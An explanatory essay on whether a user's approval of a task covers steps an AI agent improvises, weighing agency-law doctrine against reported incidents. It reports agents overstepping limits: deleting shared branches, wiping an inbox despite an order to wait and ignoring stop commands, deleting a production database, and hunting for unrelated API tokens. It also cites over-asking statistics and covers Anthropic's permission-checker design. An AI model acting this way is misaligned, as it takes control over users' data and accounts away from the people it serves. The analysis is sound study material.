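# Whether a user's approval at the start of a task covers what an AI agent improvises later

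## What a user approves when handing a task to an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system built on a language model that plans and takes actions through tools. It can search files, run commands, send email or book a table. People use AI agents to fix code, sort inboxes and arrange travel, and they assign the work in ordinary language. The user's go-ahead when assigning the work is the task approval. In agency law, the body of law on acting for others, the principal is the person on whose behalf someone else acts. With an AI agent, the principal is usually the user.

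A user approves a task before the AI agent has settled its steps. During the work, the agent may revise its plan, use a tool that nobody mentioned or do something the user didn't foresee. An improvised action is a step that the agent chooses during the task and that the user neither named nor saw in a plan. Whether the initial approval covers such a step depends on the approval's scope, which is the set of actions the user has authorized, expressly or by implication. There is no agreed way to determine that scope. Vogel (2026), who heads the AI governance organization EqualAI, observed in the opinion piece *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* that nobody has yet settled what authorization means when software takes the actions.

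### How an AI agent works through a task

An AI agent runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The program around the model combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends this text to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the tool, adds the output to the text and queries the model again, until the model stops calling tools and writes to the user. To the user, this is a single turn of conversation, but it can contain hundreds of tool calls. Codex also has a built-in tool that only updates the task plan.

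Anthropic's official guide, *How Claude Code works*, gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The AI agent might then run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The user has named only the result. The agent decides which file to edit based on an error message the user may never have read, and whether to edit a second file based on how the first repair turned out. Anthropic advises users to delegate this way, as they would to a capable colleague, without specifying which files to read or which commands to run.

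An AI agent improvises when it sees the result of one tool call and picks the next. A login may fail, or a folder may contain two files where the user remembered one, and the agent must make a choice the user had no reason to consider. To list the steps in advance, the user would have to know the results, which would mean having already done much of the work. The available tools can also change during a task. Bolin notes that outside services connected to Codex can change the tools they offer in the middle of a conversation.

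Asking for a plan first narrows the gap between what the user approves and what the AI agent does. Claude Code, for example, has a mode in which the agent explores the project and proposes a plan without editing any source files. But a plan records the steps that looked right before the work began, and the agent works in a loop so that it can depart from those steps when a result is unexpected.

On larger jobs, the AI agent may pass part of the work to sub-agents, which have their own working memory and return a summary. The main agent, not the user, writes their instructions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, these instructions take the place of the user's message inside the sub-agent, so a task the main agent came up with looks fully authorized there.

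During a long task, an agent may also lose the limits a user set at the start. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills, the program compacts the conversation into a summary. In Claude Code the summary keeps the user's requests, but Anthropic warns that it may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation. A careful user is likely to have set limits in those instructions.

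How much an agent does before the user checks on it again depends on how people set the system up. Wang, Zhu and colleagues examined 695 documented incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) and concluded that this interval largely determines what a person can notice, stop or undo when something goes wrong. The same model can fail differently on the same task when the setup changes.

### The branch clean-up

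Programmers often store a project in Git, a system that records every version of the files. A branch is a separate line of work within the project. It can exist on a programmer's own machine, on a remote server the team shares, or both.

In a case that Anthropic adapted from its internal log of AI agent misbehavior, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, wrote a pattern to match their names, and issued a command to delete them.

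None of these steps would look strange to the AI agent as it worked. It needed a list of branches and happened to fetch the server's. It also had to decide what "old" meant, which could be finished, untouched for months, or left behind by someone who has since changed jobs, and a pattern is a quick way to choose. Finally, it had to decide how to "clean up" the branches, and deletion is an ordinary reading of the phrase. The user made none of these choices, which together turned a request to tidy up into deleting work from a server where colleagues might still need it.

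Anthropic gives the case as an example of what its permission checker should stop. The checker is a separate model that decides, in the user's place, whether a proposed action may run. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. Claude Code takes snapshots of files before it edits them so users can undo bad changes, but the snapshots do not cover remote systems. A colleague with a recent copy might be able to restore a lost branch, but the user cannot count on someone having one.

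Anthropic distinguishes overeager behavior, in which the AI agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve, from honest mistakes, in which it misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by treating a shared branch as its own. In one passage of its log, Anthropic attributes a deletion of remote branches to both overeagerness and a misinterpreted instruction, so it is hard to say which kind of error this was. Either way, it is unclear whether the user's approval covered the deletion, because the user had neither told the agent to delete anything on the server nor told it to leave the server alone.

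### Ability, authorization and preference

The AI agent was able to delete the branches. Claude Code can run any command that the user could type into the same terminal, so it can delete branches on the server if the user's account can. In conventional software, an administrator gives each role a fixed set of permissions in advance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, point out that AI agents receive their authorization largely through natural language, which is ambiguous and depends on context. An AI agent's technical ability to delete the files in a workspace is therefore very little evidence that it has permission to delete them.

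Zhang and colleagues built a set of test tasks on this distinction. For each task, they wrote down the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it and the specific actions the user had not authorized, and they left the AI agent able to take those actions. In one task, the user lets the agent diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix. The researchers score completion and scope separately, so the agent is recorded as having completed the task and exceeded its scope. They found out-of-scope actions in 19.2% of all runs.

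What a user would have liked also differs from what she approved. Zhang and colleagues open with a user named Emily, who asks an AI agent to look through her work inbox and suggest messages she could archive or delete. The agent gives her suggestions, but she then finds that it has already archived some threads and deleted a few promotional emails. Emily has lost nothing important, and she might well have agreed if the agent had asked. Still, her being happy with the result cannot show that she had authorized the deletions when they happened.

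Users may also want an AI agent to check with them before it takes a step they assigned. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own computer. Trust fell most sharply, to 3.10 on a five-point scale, when the task was to draft and send an email to a professor. Students also wanted the agent to ask before acting most strongly on this task, at 4.65, even though sending the email was part of the assignment. Across the study, students regretted actions that the agent took without a preview, even when they rated the output a success. The researchers call this delegation regret and define it by what users *would have* authorized.

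That definition depends on how users would have answered a question that nobody asked them at the time, so the regret is better evidence of what they want from an AI agent than of what they had already approved. The study also cannot show how common this regret is, because its participants were twenty students at one university working with invented documents.

The agent was clearly able to delete the branches. Whether the user wanted them deleted depends on facts about the user and the team. If every deleted branch was dead, the user may be delighted. But neither the agent's ability nor the user's preference determines whether the deletion was authorized.

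### Named, forbidden and unmentioned actions

Sometimes the user's words settle whether an action is within scope. If the user had written "delete every merged branch on the server", deleting those branches would have been a named action and within scope. The agent would have broken an express limit by touching the server if the user had written "local branches only".

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was using OpenClaw to archive old email and asked it to check another inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete. The request ended with the words "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. OpenClaw began to wipe the inbox anyway. Yue twice ordered it to stop, without effect, and then ran to the computer hosting it to kill the processes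 by hand. Yue's post about the episode drew close to 10 million views, according to Ahmed (2026) in Fortune's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. Yue called it a "rookie mistake", since the setup had worked on a small "toy" list of emails but the real inbox was far larger.

Tom's Hardware attributes the failure to compaction. The contents of the inbox filled the context window, so the program compressed the conversation, losing the instruction to wait but keeping the main task. The engineering fault is serious, but the question of approval is easy. Yue had set the limit at the start and never lifted it, so its loss from the AI agent's working text did not change what Yue had authorized.

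Wang and colleagues cite another such case from July 2025, in which an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on code changes and other actions. Here, too, we can see that the deletion was out of scope without a theory of consent.

Emily and Yue both asked for suggestions about what to archive or delete. The main difference is that Yue added seven words forbidding the agent to act. Emily did not, so anyone who thinks her AI agent overstepped has to argue that she implied the same restriction, based on what people normally mean by "suggest". That may be a good argument.

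*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents on harmless programming tasks, starts from the observation that users rarely list which actions are off-limits, so the agent has to infer the scope from context. In one comparison of four products, three destroyed the same leftover settings file. Listing every prohibited action in advance would take as much foresight as listing every step.

AI agents also take actions the user never mentioned outside programming, and these actions include more than deletion. Vogel reports that the investor Jason Yeh asked an AI assistant to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and Yeh faced a $200 cancellation fee. In one of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the user wanted this quarter's target figure from the AI agent's workspace, but the agent searched the home directory outside that workspace and read a private finance file. Yeh had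 not forbidden a booking, and the test user had not said the rest of the computer was off-limits. Doubt about how far the first approval extends arises in cases like these, where the user said nothing about the action.

### What users report

Many users complain about such steps. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and Georgia Tech gathered 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They searched these for delegation failures, their term for cases where an AI agent departs from how the user expected it to carry out a task. They did not count simple lack of skill, such as failing to solve a coding problem.

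They began with 120 posts that described such failures, 15 from each community, and sorted them into categories. A language model then searched larger samples for kinds of failure that the first list had missed, and a researcher reviewed each candidate. The result was MANDATE, a taxonomy of 23 categories in seven groups. An automated classifier applied it to the whole collection and found 4,367 posts that described at least one failure, with 6,623 separate instances among them. Six of the categories bear on approval:

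| What the user reported | Instances | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| It departed from the expected course or an agreed plan | 763 | 11.5% |
| It acted outside the intended scope of the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| It took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| It asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |
| It exceeded its scope in handing work to sub-agents | 42 | 0.6% |

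The 498 reports of scope expansion and the 276 of acting without asking most closely resemble the branch clean-up. There are more reports of ignored instructions than of these two combined, so missing instructions are far from the only cause of trouble.

None of these figures measures how often AI agents overstep. The posts come from people who chose to write, mostly in programming communities, and nobody knows how many tasks went by without complaint. People have more reason to write about vanished files than about one needless question, which may partly explain why the count for asking too often is so low. The classifier also missed failures. It found about two thirds of those the researchers had identified in 95 hand-labeled posts, and it could have done worse on the full collection, since most of those 95 were posts it had already flagged.

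In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues tested this directly by showing 73 experienced users short scenarios from five categories per person and asking whether the same thing had ever happened to them. The ranking of the categories by personal experience had almost no relation to their ranking on Reddit, with a rank correlation of 0.031, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no connection. The survey's ranking is also rough, because only 14 to 17 people judged each category.

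The survey is more informative about what users mind. Participants rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at 1.93 out of 5. They placed acting without asking among the failures that are both severe and hard to notice, so users probably never find out about some improvised actions and never report them on Reddit. After an AI agent overstepped, one participant discarded its changes, redid the repair by hand and from then on stated the limits of each task. Stating limits forbids actions the user would otherwise have left unmentioned, but only those the user has learned to expect.

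### Four views of the first approval

There are four main views on whether a user's approval covers steps the user didn't mention. The most permissive is that approving a goal covers whatever the goal reasonably needs. Similarly, in law, an agent (a person who acts for a principal and under the principal's control) can have actual authority to take steps that nobody spelled out. Actual authority is the power to act that comes from the principal's own words and conduct. A stricter view is that approval covers only what the user asked for, so an improvised action is out of scope until the user says otherwise. A third view is that approval covers the task as it stood at the start, so the AI agent must ask for approval again when the task changes. The most skeptical view is that users who cannot foresee the steps cannot give informed approval at the start.

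## The view that approving a goal covers the steps it reasonably needs

On the widest view of approval, a user who sets a goal also authorizes the steps a sensible person would expect it to involve, including steps the user never thought of. People delegate work so that someone else can figure out how to do it, and they would gain little from delegating if they had to foresee every step.

Agency law has long treated approval of a task as covering the steps it reasonably needs. Open Casebook's *Agency*, part of a free textbook for American law students, gives the example of a principal who tells a legal agent to drive a package across the country. The legal agent may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, although nobody mentioned it, but buying a gaming system would fall outside the job.

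Principals often leave the means open on purpose. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites two reasons from the legal scholar Deborah DeMott. A principal may expect a trained legal agent to make a better decision when the time comes, or may think it impossible to describe every contingency in advance. Even detailed instructions require judgment. If a user writes "delete every merged branch on the server" without considering the branch that a colleague merged last week and began using again this morning, someone still has to decide whether to delete it.

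Another argument for this view is based on fairness. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that the law lets people act through agents while ensuring that they don't escape the consequences of their choices. By the same reasoning, a user who enjoys the convenience of a loosely worded request shouldn't be able to treat every unmentioned step that goes badly as unauthorized. This argument is limited, because a user can bear the consequences of a step without having approved it.

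### The test of actual authority

American courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under Section 2.01 (*Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006), a legal agent has actual authority when, at the time of acting, he or she reasonably believes that the principal wants the action. That belief must rest on what the principal has said or done towards the legal agent, which the Restatement calls the principal's "manifestations".

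In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, an administrative assistant reads in a trade magazine that bike-shop owners like their assistants to fetch coffee, so the assistant buys a coffee and asks the seller to bill the owner. The assistant probably had no actual authority, because the idea came from a magazine and not from the owner. Similarly, an AI agent can use what it learned from its training data about what users generally like to interpret a request, but not as a substitute for a request.

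Under Section 2.02, actual authority includes express authority, which covers what the principal told the legal agent to do, and implied authority, which covers "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". For example, an auctioneer hired to sell goods may accept bids, because that is how auctioneers sell things. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a 1999 Texas case about a chicken-processing plant in a remote location, in which the authority to recruit and hire workers included the authority to arrange their housing and transportation.

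The legal agent must also interpret the principal reasonably. If the legal agent knows what this principal means, that meaning counts. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the legal agent's position would understand the principal in context. The context includes the legal agent's duty of loyalty and the circumstances they have notice of.

An agent's authority can be narrower than the principal's words suggest if the agent knows the principal meant something narrower. In one of Open Casebook's exercises, a photographer authorizes a business manager to endorse and deposit checks. The manager believes, from what the photographer has said, that this doesn't include making other agreements. One check has a line on the back stating that whoever endorses it releases all claims against the magazine that issued it. Under the test, the manager has no actual authority to release those claims,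 even though the same signature deposits the check. An AI agent faces the same problem whenever a single click both submits a form and accepts a contract.

Courts have had to decide which steps a goal includes. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises–Nebraska*, reprinted by Open Casebook, Frank Koricic had signed medical papers for his elderly mother, Manda Baker, for years. When she entered a nursing home in 2005, she trusted him to do whatever needed to be done in the office. One of the papers he signed there was an agreement to settle disputes by arbitration instead of in court. Signing it was not a condition of admission, as noted at the top of the agreement. Nebraska's Supreme Court held that his authority covered the papers the home required, but not an optional agreement that gave up her right to a jury trial.

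The court reached this result even though Baker's instructions were about as broad as they could be. She had left everything to her son, but the court read "whatever needed to be done" to mean only what was required for admission.

In *Dye v. Tamko*, a 2018 federal appeals case, homeowners hired roofers who ordered and opened shingles with the manufacturer's terms, including an arbitration requirement, printed on the package. The court held that the roofers' authority to buy the shingles let them accept those terms for the homeowners. The American Law Institute (2018) reported that the court relied on a comment to section 2.02. According to the comment, it is natural to assume that someone who wants a thing done also wants the necessary steps taken in the usual way. The roofers could not buy those shingles without the terms, whereas Koricic could have admitted his mother without the agreement.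 So implied authority can cover a serious step if the job can't be done without it, but may not cover a step that merely comes with the same paperwork.

### Authority at the time of acting

The test applies when the legal agent acts, not when the principal gives the instruction. Desai and Riedl illustrate this with a manager who, at 3 p.m., tells an assistant to get a document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. The manager says it is urgent and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant chooses a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant likely had implied authority to do so, given the urgency and the lack of a price limit.

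If the assistant had found at 7 p.m. that every courier had closed, taking the document by train might have been reasonable, though it would have been odd at 3 p.m. The same instruction from the manager can authorize different steps as the facts change. This makes the test attractive for AI agents, which choose each step after seeing the result of the last.

Under section 3.09, actual authority also ends when new circumstances mean the legal agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. If the recipient emails at 4 p.m. to say that tomorrow's meeting is canceled, the assistant should not spend $150 on the courier, even though the manager never withdrew the instruction. An AI agent that plans a purchase in the morning and makes it at noon would likewise have to consider what it has learned in between. On the wide view, then, the first approval can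 lapse even if the user never cancels it.

The timing also keeps hindsight out of the decision. As Desai and Riedl note, a principal who grants broad discretion may come to regret it, but reasonable actions within that discretion still bind the principal. Nor does a lucky result authorize a step that nobody could reasonably have thought the principal wanted. (The principal can accept it afterwards, which is a separate doctrine called ratification.)

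### The duties that come with discretion

Section 8.09 limits this discretion by requiring a legal agent to act only within actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions. The agent must therefore keep to an express limit even if breaking it would help. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) varies the delivery example by giving the assistant a limit of $100. The assistant may choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service that seems less reliable. If it spends $150 and this turns out to exceed its authority, it owes the extra $50.

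Section 8.11 adds a duty to inform. Kolt explains that a legal agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to have, or that are material to the legal agent's duties. The duty covers facts the legal agent knows or should know. It matters for the wide view because a principal who doesn't know what is happening can't step in. If the assistant reports that the price has doubled, the manager can set a limit or call the delivery off. But a legal agent who is within scope can report a step and carry on without asking.

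Kolt doubts that this duty carries over easily to AI agents, since researchers can't reliably establish what an agent "knows" or whether it communicates this accurately. Desai and Riedl are more optimistic. They think developers can require software to report information and leave it little room to disobey, unlike a human. Kolt's worry seems less serious for simple facts. If a booking site returned the words "sold out", the agent's log contains them, and we can conclude that the user should have been told without settling what the agent "knows". It is much harder to establish why the agent preferred one airline to another.

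Section 8.01 also imposes a duty of loyalty, which requires a legal agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. According to a comment to that section quoted by Kolt, this duty means principals don't need to attach explicit prohibitions to every grant of authority. The manager doesn't have to tell the assistant not to choose a courier that pays the assistant a commission. Much of the case for the wide view depends on this duty, because leaving things unsaid is safer when whoever fills the gaps must do so in your favor.

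### Ambiguous instructions and emergencies

Sometimes an instruction has two reasonable meanings. The classic English case is *Ireland v Livingston* (1872). Merchants in Liverpool wrote to their agents in Mauritius ordering 500 tons of sugar, and added that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped in finding a suitable ship. The agents could get only about 400 tons within the price limit, and they shipped it. The merchants refused the sugar, arguing that they had wanted a single cargo of roughly the full amount. The House of Lords held that the order was ambiguous and that the agents had adopted a reasonable meaning in good faith, so the merchants couldn't reject the shipment on the ground that they had meant something else.

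American law is similar. The online course provider Sophia explains that a legal agent who acts reasonably on an ambiguous instruction is not liable for damages if the principal later repudiates the action. The principal therefore bears the risk of giving unclear instructions.

But a letter from Liverpool took weeks to reach Mauritius, and later English judges have been less forgiving of legal agents who could easily have asked. In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), Lord Justice Robert Goff suggested, citing modern communications as a reason, that when an ambiguity is obvious from the document and time permits, a legal agent may have to clear it up with the principal before acting. Kolt also accepts that legal agents must sometimes seek clarification, but points out that each question burdens the principal and can undermine the value of delegating.

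By this standard, the AI agent seems wrong to have guessed what "old" meant when it cleaned up the branches, because the user was probably still at the keyboard and could have explained in seconds. It lacked the good excuse for guessing that the agents in *Ireland v Livingston* had. Guessing might have been acceptable if the AI agent had only been choosing between two ways of listing the branches, because a wrong guess would have done almost no harm.

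A legal agent may go beyond the ordinary limits mainly in emergencies. Kolt gives the example of appointing a subagent, someone who takes on part of the agent's work. This normally requires the principal's consent, but the agent may do it without consent in unforeseen circumstances if contacting the principal is not feasible and the principal's interests need protecting. Medical law has a comparable rule for surgeons who find something unexpected during an operation.

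Courts enforce the requirement to contact the principal. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), bad weather and a strike delayed a shipment of tomatoes from Jersey. The tomatoes were going bad, so the railway sold them locally. It still had to compensate the owner, because it could have asked for instructions first. Most users of AI agents carry a phone, so an AI agent will rarely be able to use an emergency to justify acting without instructions. An agent that finds a leaked password at 3 a.m. and can't wake the user has a fair argument for disabling the password. A sale that ends at midnight is a much weaker excuse, because missing a discount doesn't usually endanger the user's interests.

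### Booking a trip when the flight is full

Suppose a user in Chicago tells an AI agent, "Book my trip to Boston for Thursday morning's conference. There's a flight on Wednesday evening for about $250. Use my saved card." The AI agent finds the flight is full. What could an agent under agency law do in the same position?

We should start with what the user said and what they were trying to achieve. The user named a flight to get to the conference. If that flight is full, a reasonable person would conclude that the user still wants to go and that another flight might do. But if the AI agent knew that the user had picked the flight to travel with a colleague, the full flight might be a reason to stop, because the user might prefer to move the whole trip.

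The AI agent finds a similarly priced seat on a flight to Providence, about 50 miles from Boston. People booking travel usually consider nearby airports, and the user would arrive in time, but they would need a late train or an expensive taxi. If the user's calendar shows that a friend is picking them up at Boston's airport, the agent can see a strong reason not to choose Providence. Without such a fact, I expect reasonable people to disagree about this step, and that is a reason to ask the user if they are available.

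There is also a later flight straight to Boston for $330. The user's "about $250" was the price they expected to pay, not a limit, and an extra $80 to reach an important event is probably incidental to the task. If the fare were $900, the agent could no longer assume that the user wanted the trip, since they might rather watch the conference online. If the user had written "no more than $300", their approval would not cover the $330 fare, even for the last seat on the last flight.

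Suppose the AI agent chooses the $330 flight and the saved card is declined. The airline's website offers to open a credit account in the user's name, with approval in one minute. The AI agent has no other card, so opening the account may be the only way to finish the booking without contacting the user. Someone who looked only at the word "necessary" in section 2.02 might conclude that the user had authorized opening the account.

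If the user's card is declined, the AI agent should stop and tell the user rather than open a credit account to pay for the flight. Under section 2.01, the legal agent must reasonably believe that the principal wants the action, and a person who asks for a flight has given no sign of wanting a new debt or a lender's inquiry into their finances. The user could also provide another card. The credit account resembles the arbitration agreement in *Koricic*, which came up during an authorized task but was not part of it. Open Casebook gives a more obvious example of the same error, in which an assistant asked for a cup of coffee buys a $12,000 espresso machine so that there will always be coffee.

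Whichever flight it books, the AI agent should report that the original was full, what it booked instead and how much it paid. If seats are selling quickly and the user doesn't answer, a ticket with free cancellation is much easier to defend than a non-refundable one. The Restatement test does not mention reversibility, but a reasonable person in the agent's position would consider it.

The wide view therefore still limits what an AI agent may do. It does not excuse the AI assistant that booked a table when the investor Jason Yeh asked it to find open dinner reservations, because booking a table is not a step towards finding out which tables are free. Nor does it cover deleting emails when a user has asked only for suggestions. In both cases the user wanted information, and the agent already had everything it needed to provide it.

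### Implied authority and value alignment

Computer scientists also recognize that instructions leave things unstated, because nobody can list all the behavior that a developer's or user's objective should rule out in a complicated environment. Kolt's example is a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months with a $100,000 investment. The user doesn't specify which website to use, whom to sell to or how to advertise. The broader the goal, the more actions could count as serving it, and the more the user relies on the AI agent's judgment.

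Riedl and Desai connect this problem with implied authority. They compare actual authority to a specification, the programmer's statement of what software should do. When the specification doesn't cover a situation, agency law relies on what the legal agent can reasonably understand. AI developers rely on value alignment, which means getting a system to act according to human values when its objective is incomplete. They do this partly by training models on examples of preferred answers and on ratings of the models' output, usually with the aim of making them helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai argue that this training also makes models better at inferring what a user left out of a request.

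This view doesn't always work. When a Washington Post reporter used OpenAI's Operator, an early AI agent that controlled a web browser, it bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and delivery. Operator was supposed to ask before any significant action, but the reporter said it had not. Riedl and Desai suggest that someone sent to buy groceries has an implied instruction to get them at the best price. They add that even this instruction is hard to apply during a bird flu outbreak, when the agent has to weigh a very high price against coming back without a staple food.

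The comparison between implied authority and value alignment is useful, but it fits only part of the legal test. Training on many people's ratings may help a model interpret a request as a reasonable person would. But section 2.02 gives priority to what the legal agent knows about this principal's meaning. A model can be well aligned in general and still lack the information that this user hates early flights. Desai and Riedl recognize the gap between general principles and individual preferences, and propose that AI agents explain irreversible steps before taking them. In the delivery example, the AI agent would tell the manager that it was choosing the $150 courier because the job was urgent and had no price limit, and the manager could then set one.

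This would help, although Desai and Riedl themselves warn that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision. The price and the chosen courier are the most useful parts of the message because the manager can check them. Desai and Riedl also want more research on when an agent should clarify its scope at the start and when it should ask for confirmation just before acting. An agent that confirmed every action would be safe but frustrating, and would lose much of the wide view's appeal.

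Desai and Riedl identify two things that value alignment lacks, one of which is loyalty. If a user asks for a phonograph for under $450, an AI agent might buy one for $350 although another seller has the identical model for $300, because the AI company earns a commission from the more expensive seller. The purchase is within the user's budget and the AI agent was helpful, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. They point to OpenAI's February 2025 rules for its models, which ranked instructions from the platform and the developer above the user's. A company could therefore give an AI agent secret instructions that conflict with what the user wants.

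The other missing element is disclosure to third parties. Desai and Riedl argue that a hotel or shop should be able to tell that it is dealing with an AI agent acting for someone. Agency law encourages this disclosure but does not require it. It is separate from the duty to inform the principal, and it is less relevant than the loyalty problem to whether the user approved a step. An AI agent with divided loyalty can stay within every limit a user has stated and still make a choice that the user would never knowingly have approved.

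### Whether the test can apply to software

The main objection to the wide view is that AI agents are not agents in the legal sense. Under the Restatement, both principal and agent must be persons, a category that includes organizations with legal capacity but not software. According to a University of Oxford law-faculty blog post (2025), the legal definition does not necessarily cover everything people in business or academia call an "agent". Both sides must also agree to the relationship, and Desai and Riedl hold that software cannot have a consensual relationship with a human.

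*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, gives reasons to think this is more than a technicality. Human agents obey their duties partly because they care about their income, reputation and freedom. If a seller tells a real estate agent to hide a crack in the house, the agent may refuse for fear of losing a license or being sued. A model without safety guardrails would write the listing as told, because it has no license to lose. A court can order the company behind the AI agent to pay, but the company must then find a technical way to change the model's behavior, and it may not succeed.

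An AI agent's loyalty is also divided from the start, because the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it and the developer who builds a product around it all give it instructions before the user types anything. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that a model can't offer a user the undivided loyalty that agency law expects. Complete loyalty to the user would be dangerous, since the AI agent would carry out illegal or harmful orders. The provider could take on the duties of a legal agent itself, but it can narrow those duties in its terms of service, which few users can negotiate.

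Kolt also argues that pay and penalties influence people because people have interests of their own, which AI agents may lack. Giving an AI agent a financial interest would create the conflicts that agency law tries to prevent. Many failures of AI agents, such as misreading a fare table, also come from a lack of competence, which loyalty would not fix.

I think this objection succeeds against one argument for the wide view. A principal can safely leave things unsaid because a legal agent owes loyalty and will suffer for disloyalty, but users of AI agents don't have that protection.

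But the test can still serve as a standard for reading instructions. Desai and Riedl reject the idea that AI agents are equivalent to human ones, and use agency law only to describe the goals and harms that developers should keep in mind. A person reviewing the log of the Boston booking can ask what the user said, what the AI agent had found out and how a reasonable person would have understood the request at that point. Answering these questions doesn't require the AI agent to be a person, to own anything or to fear a lawsuit. Section 2.01 also requires the legal agent to actually believe that the principal wants the action. Kolt notes that it is controversial to attribute beliefs to AI agents at all, so the reviewer has to drop that requirement and ask only whether the belief would have been reasonable.

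Using the test this way means reading the request as a loyal assistant would, even though the AI agent may not be loyal. The agent's loyalty matters little for many steps, such as choosing which source file to open first, because nobody stands to gain from the choice. It matters more when the agent chooses a seller or shares the user's data, because the provider may gain. Users have more reason to set explicit limits on those steps, and reviewers have more reason to doubt that silence meant consent.

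Even a loyal AI agent would face a further difficulty, because implied authority depends heavily on custom. An auctioneer has implied authority to accept bids because auctioneers have done so for centuries and everyone who hires one knows it. People have used AI agents for only a few years, and their expectations are unsettled. The students who tested OpenClaw wanted it to check with them before sending an email they had assigned it to send. A human assistant would probably have sent it without checking. If users generally expect AI agents to do less on their own than human assistants, then a reasonable reading of their requests will be narrower, even under the test that agency law uses for people.

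## The view that approval covers only what the user asked for

On the narrow view, a user's approval of a task covers only the actions the user asked for. If the agent improvises a step the user didn't mention, that step is out of scope until the user agrees to it. This is the simplest policy if users expect AI agents to do little on their own.

Nobody can list every step or every prohibition in advance, so an AI agent will sometimes consider a step the user never mentioned. Under the wide view, the agent can take that step without asking, and a user like Emily, who asked only for suggestions about her inbox, finds out about the deletions afterwards. The narrow view requires the agent to ask or leave the step out, which usually causes a delay. A delay is easier to fix than a deletion, because Emily can give permission in a second but may never recover a deleted email.

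The narrow view also suits an assistant whose loyalty is uncertain, because it leaves less for the assistant to decide. A language model can write a plausible argument for almost any step that would help finish a task. If such an argument were enough to bring a step within the user's approval, the limits on an AI agent would depend on how well it argues.

### Overstepping without damage

Zhang and colleagues hold that an AI agent that exceeds its assignment has failed the user whatever the outcome, because the user loses control over what happens in their name. They would object to what happened in Emily's case, even though she lost nothing important and people who judge AI agents by their results would see little to complain about. One of their examples is an agent that adds a reaction, such as a thumbs-up, to the user's own pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project). Nobody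 loses data or money, but the user didn't ask for it. Of their 286 test tasks, 101 involve out-of-scope actions that cause no direct harm to safety or privacy.

Most people would say a house-sitter who reads the owner's diary has done something wrong, even if the owner never finds out and nothing is damaged, because the owner let them in to feed the cat. Emily likewise gets to decide what happens to her email. If harm were the only test, an AI agent that predicted her wishes perfectly could run her whole inbox without permission, and she would have no grounds for complaint.

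A standard that depends on the result also gives an AI agent little practical guidance, because the agent has to choose before anyone knows the result. Emily only knew that she had lost nothing important because she checked. In professional settings, the user may also have to answer for what the agent did, as Zhang and colleagues note.

If software can't wrong anybody, Emily's complaint is against the company that built or deployed the AI agent, and she has still lost the same control over her inbox. A more serious objection is that the argument doesn't establish where the scope of Emily's approval ends. Someone who holds the wide view can agree that overstepping is wrong even when harmless, and still think her approval covers whatever her goal reasonably needs. The narrow view therefore also needs a rule for interpreting requests.

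### The rule in Claude Code

Anthropic wrote such a rule for the permission checker that replaces most approval prompts in Claude Code's auto mode. The checker must decide whether the user authorized an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action relates to the user's goal. The user's prompt sets what is authorized, and in Anthropic's words, "everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise". The checker treats even "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction.

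The checker reads the user's messages and the AI agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary. Anthropic removed the commentary so that the agent couldn't talk the checker into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with cases adapted from its internal log. In one, a user working on a cluster, a group of shared computers, typed "cancel my job", where a job is a program submitted to run. The AI agent listed the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The checker would block this because the agent, not the user, had chosen which job to cancel. The user may have meant a different one, and the chosen job could belong to a colleague.

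In another case, an AI agent hit a login error partway through a task. Instead of asking for access, it searched configuration files and other settings for API tokens, which work like passwords for programs. The checker would block the search because someone may have issued those tokens for a different task. This case is a good test of the two views because the task may have needed a working login, and the agent could describe the search as a necessary step. On the narrower view, a user who provides one login has not offered every other login on the computer. Similarly, an electrician whose key doesn't open the basement would normally call the owner before searching the desk for another.

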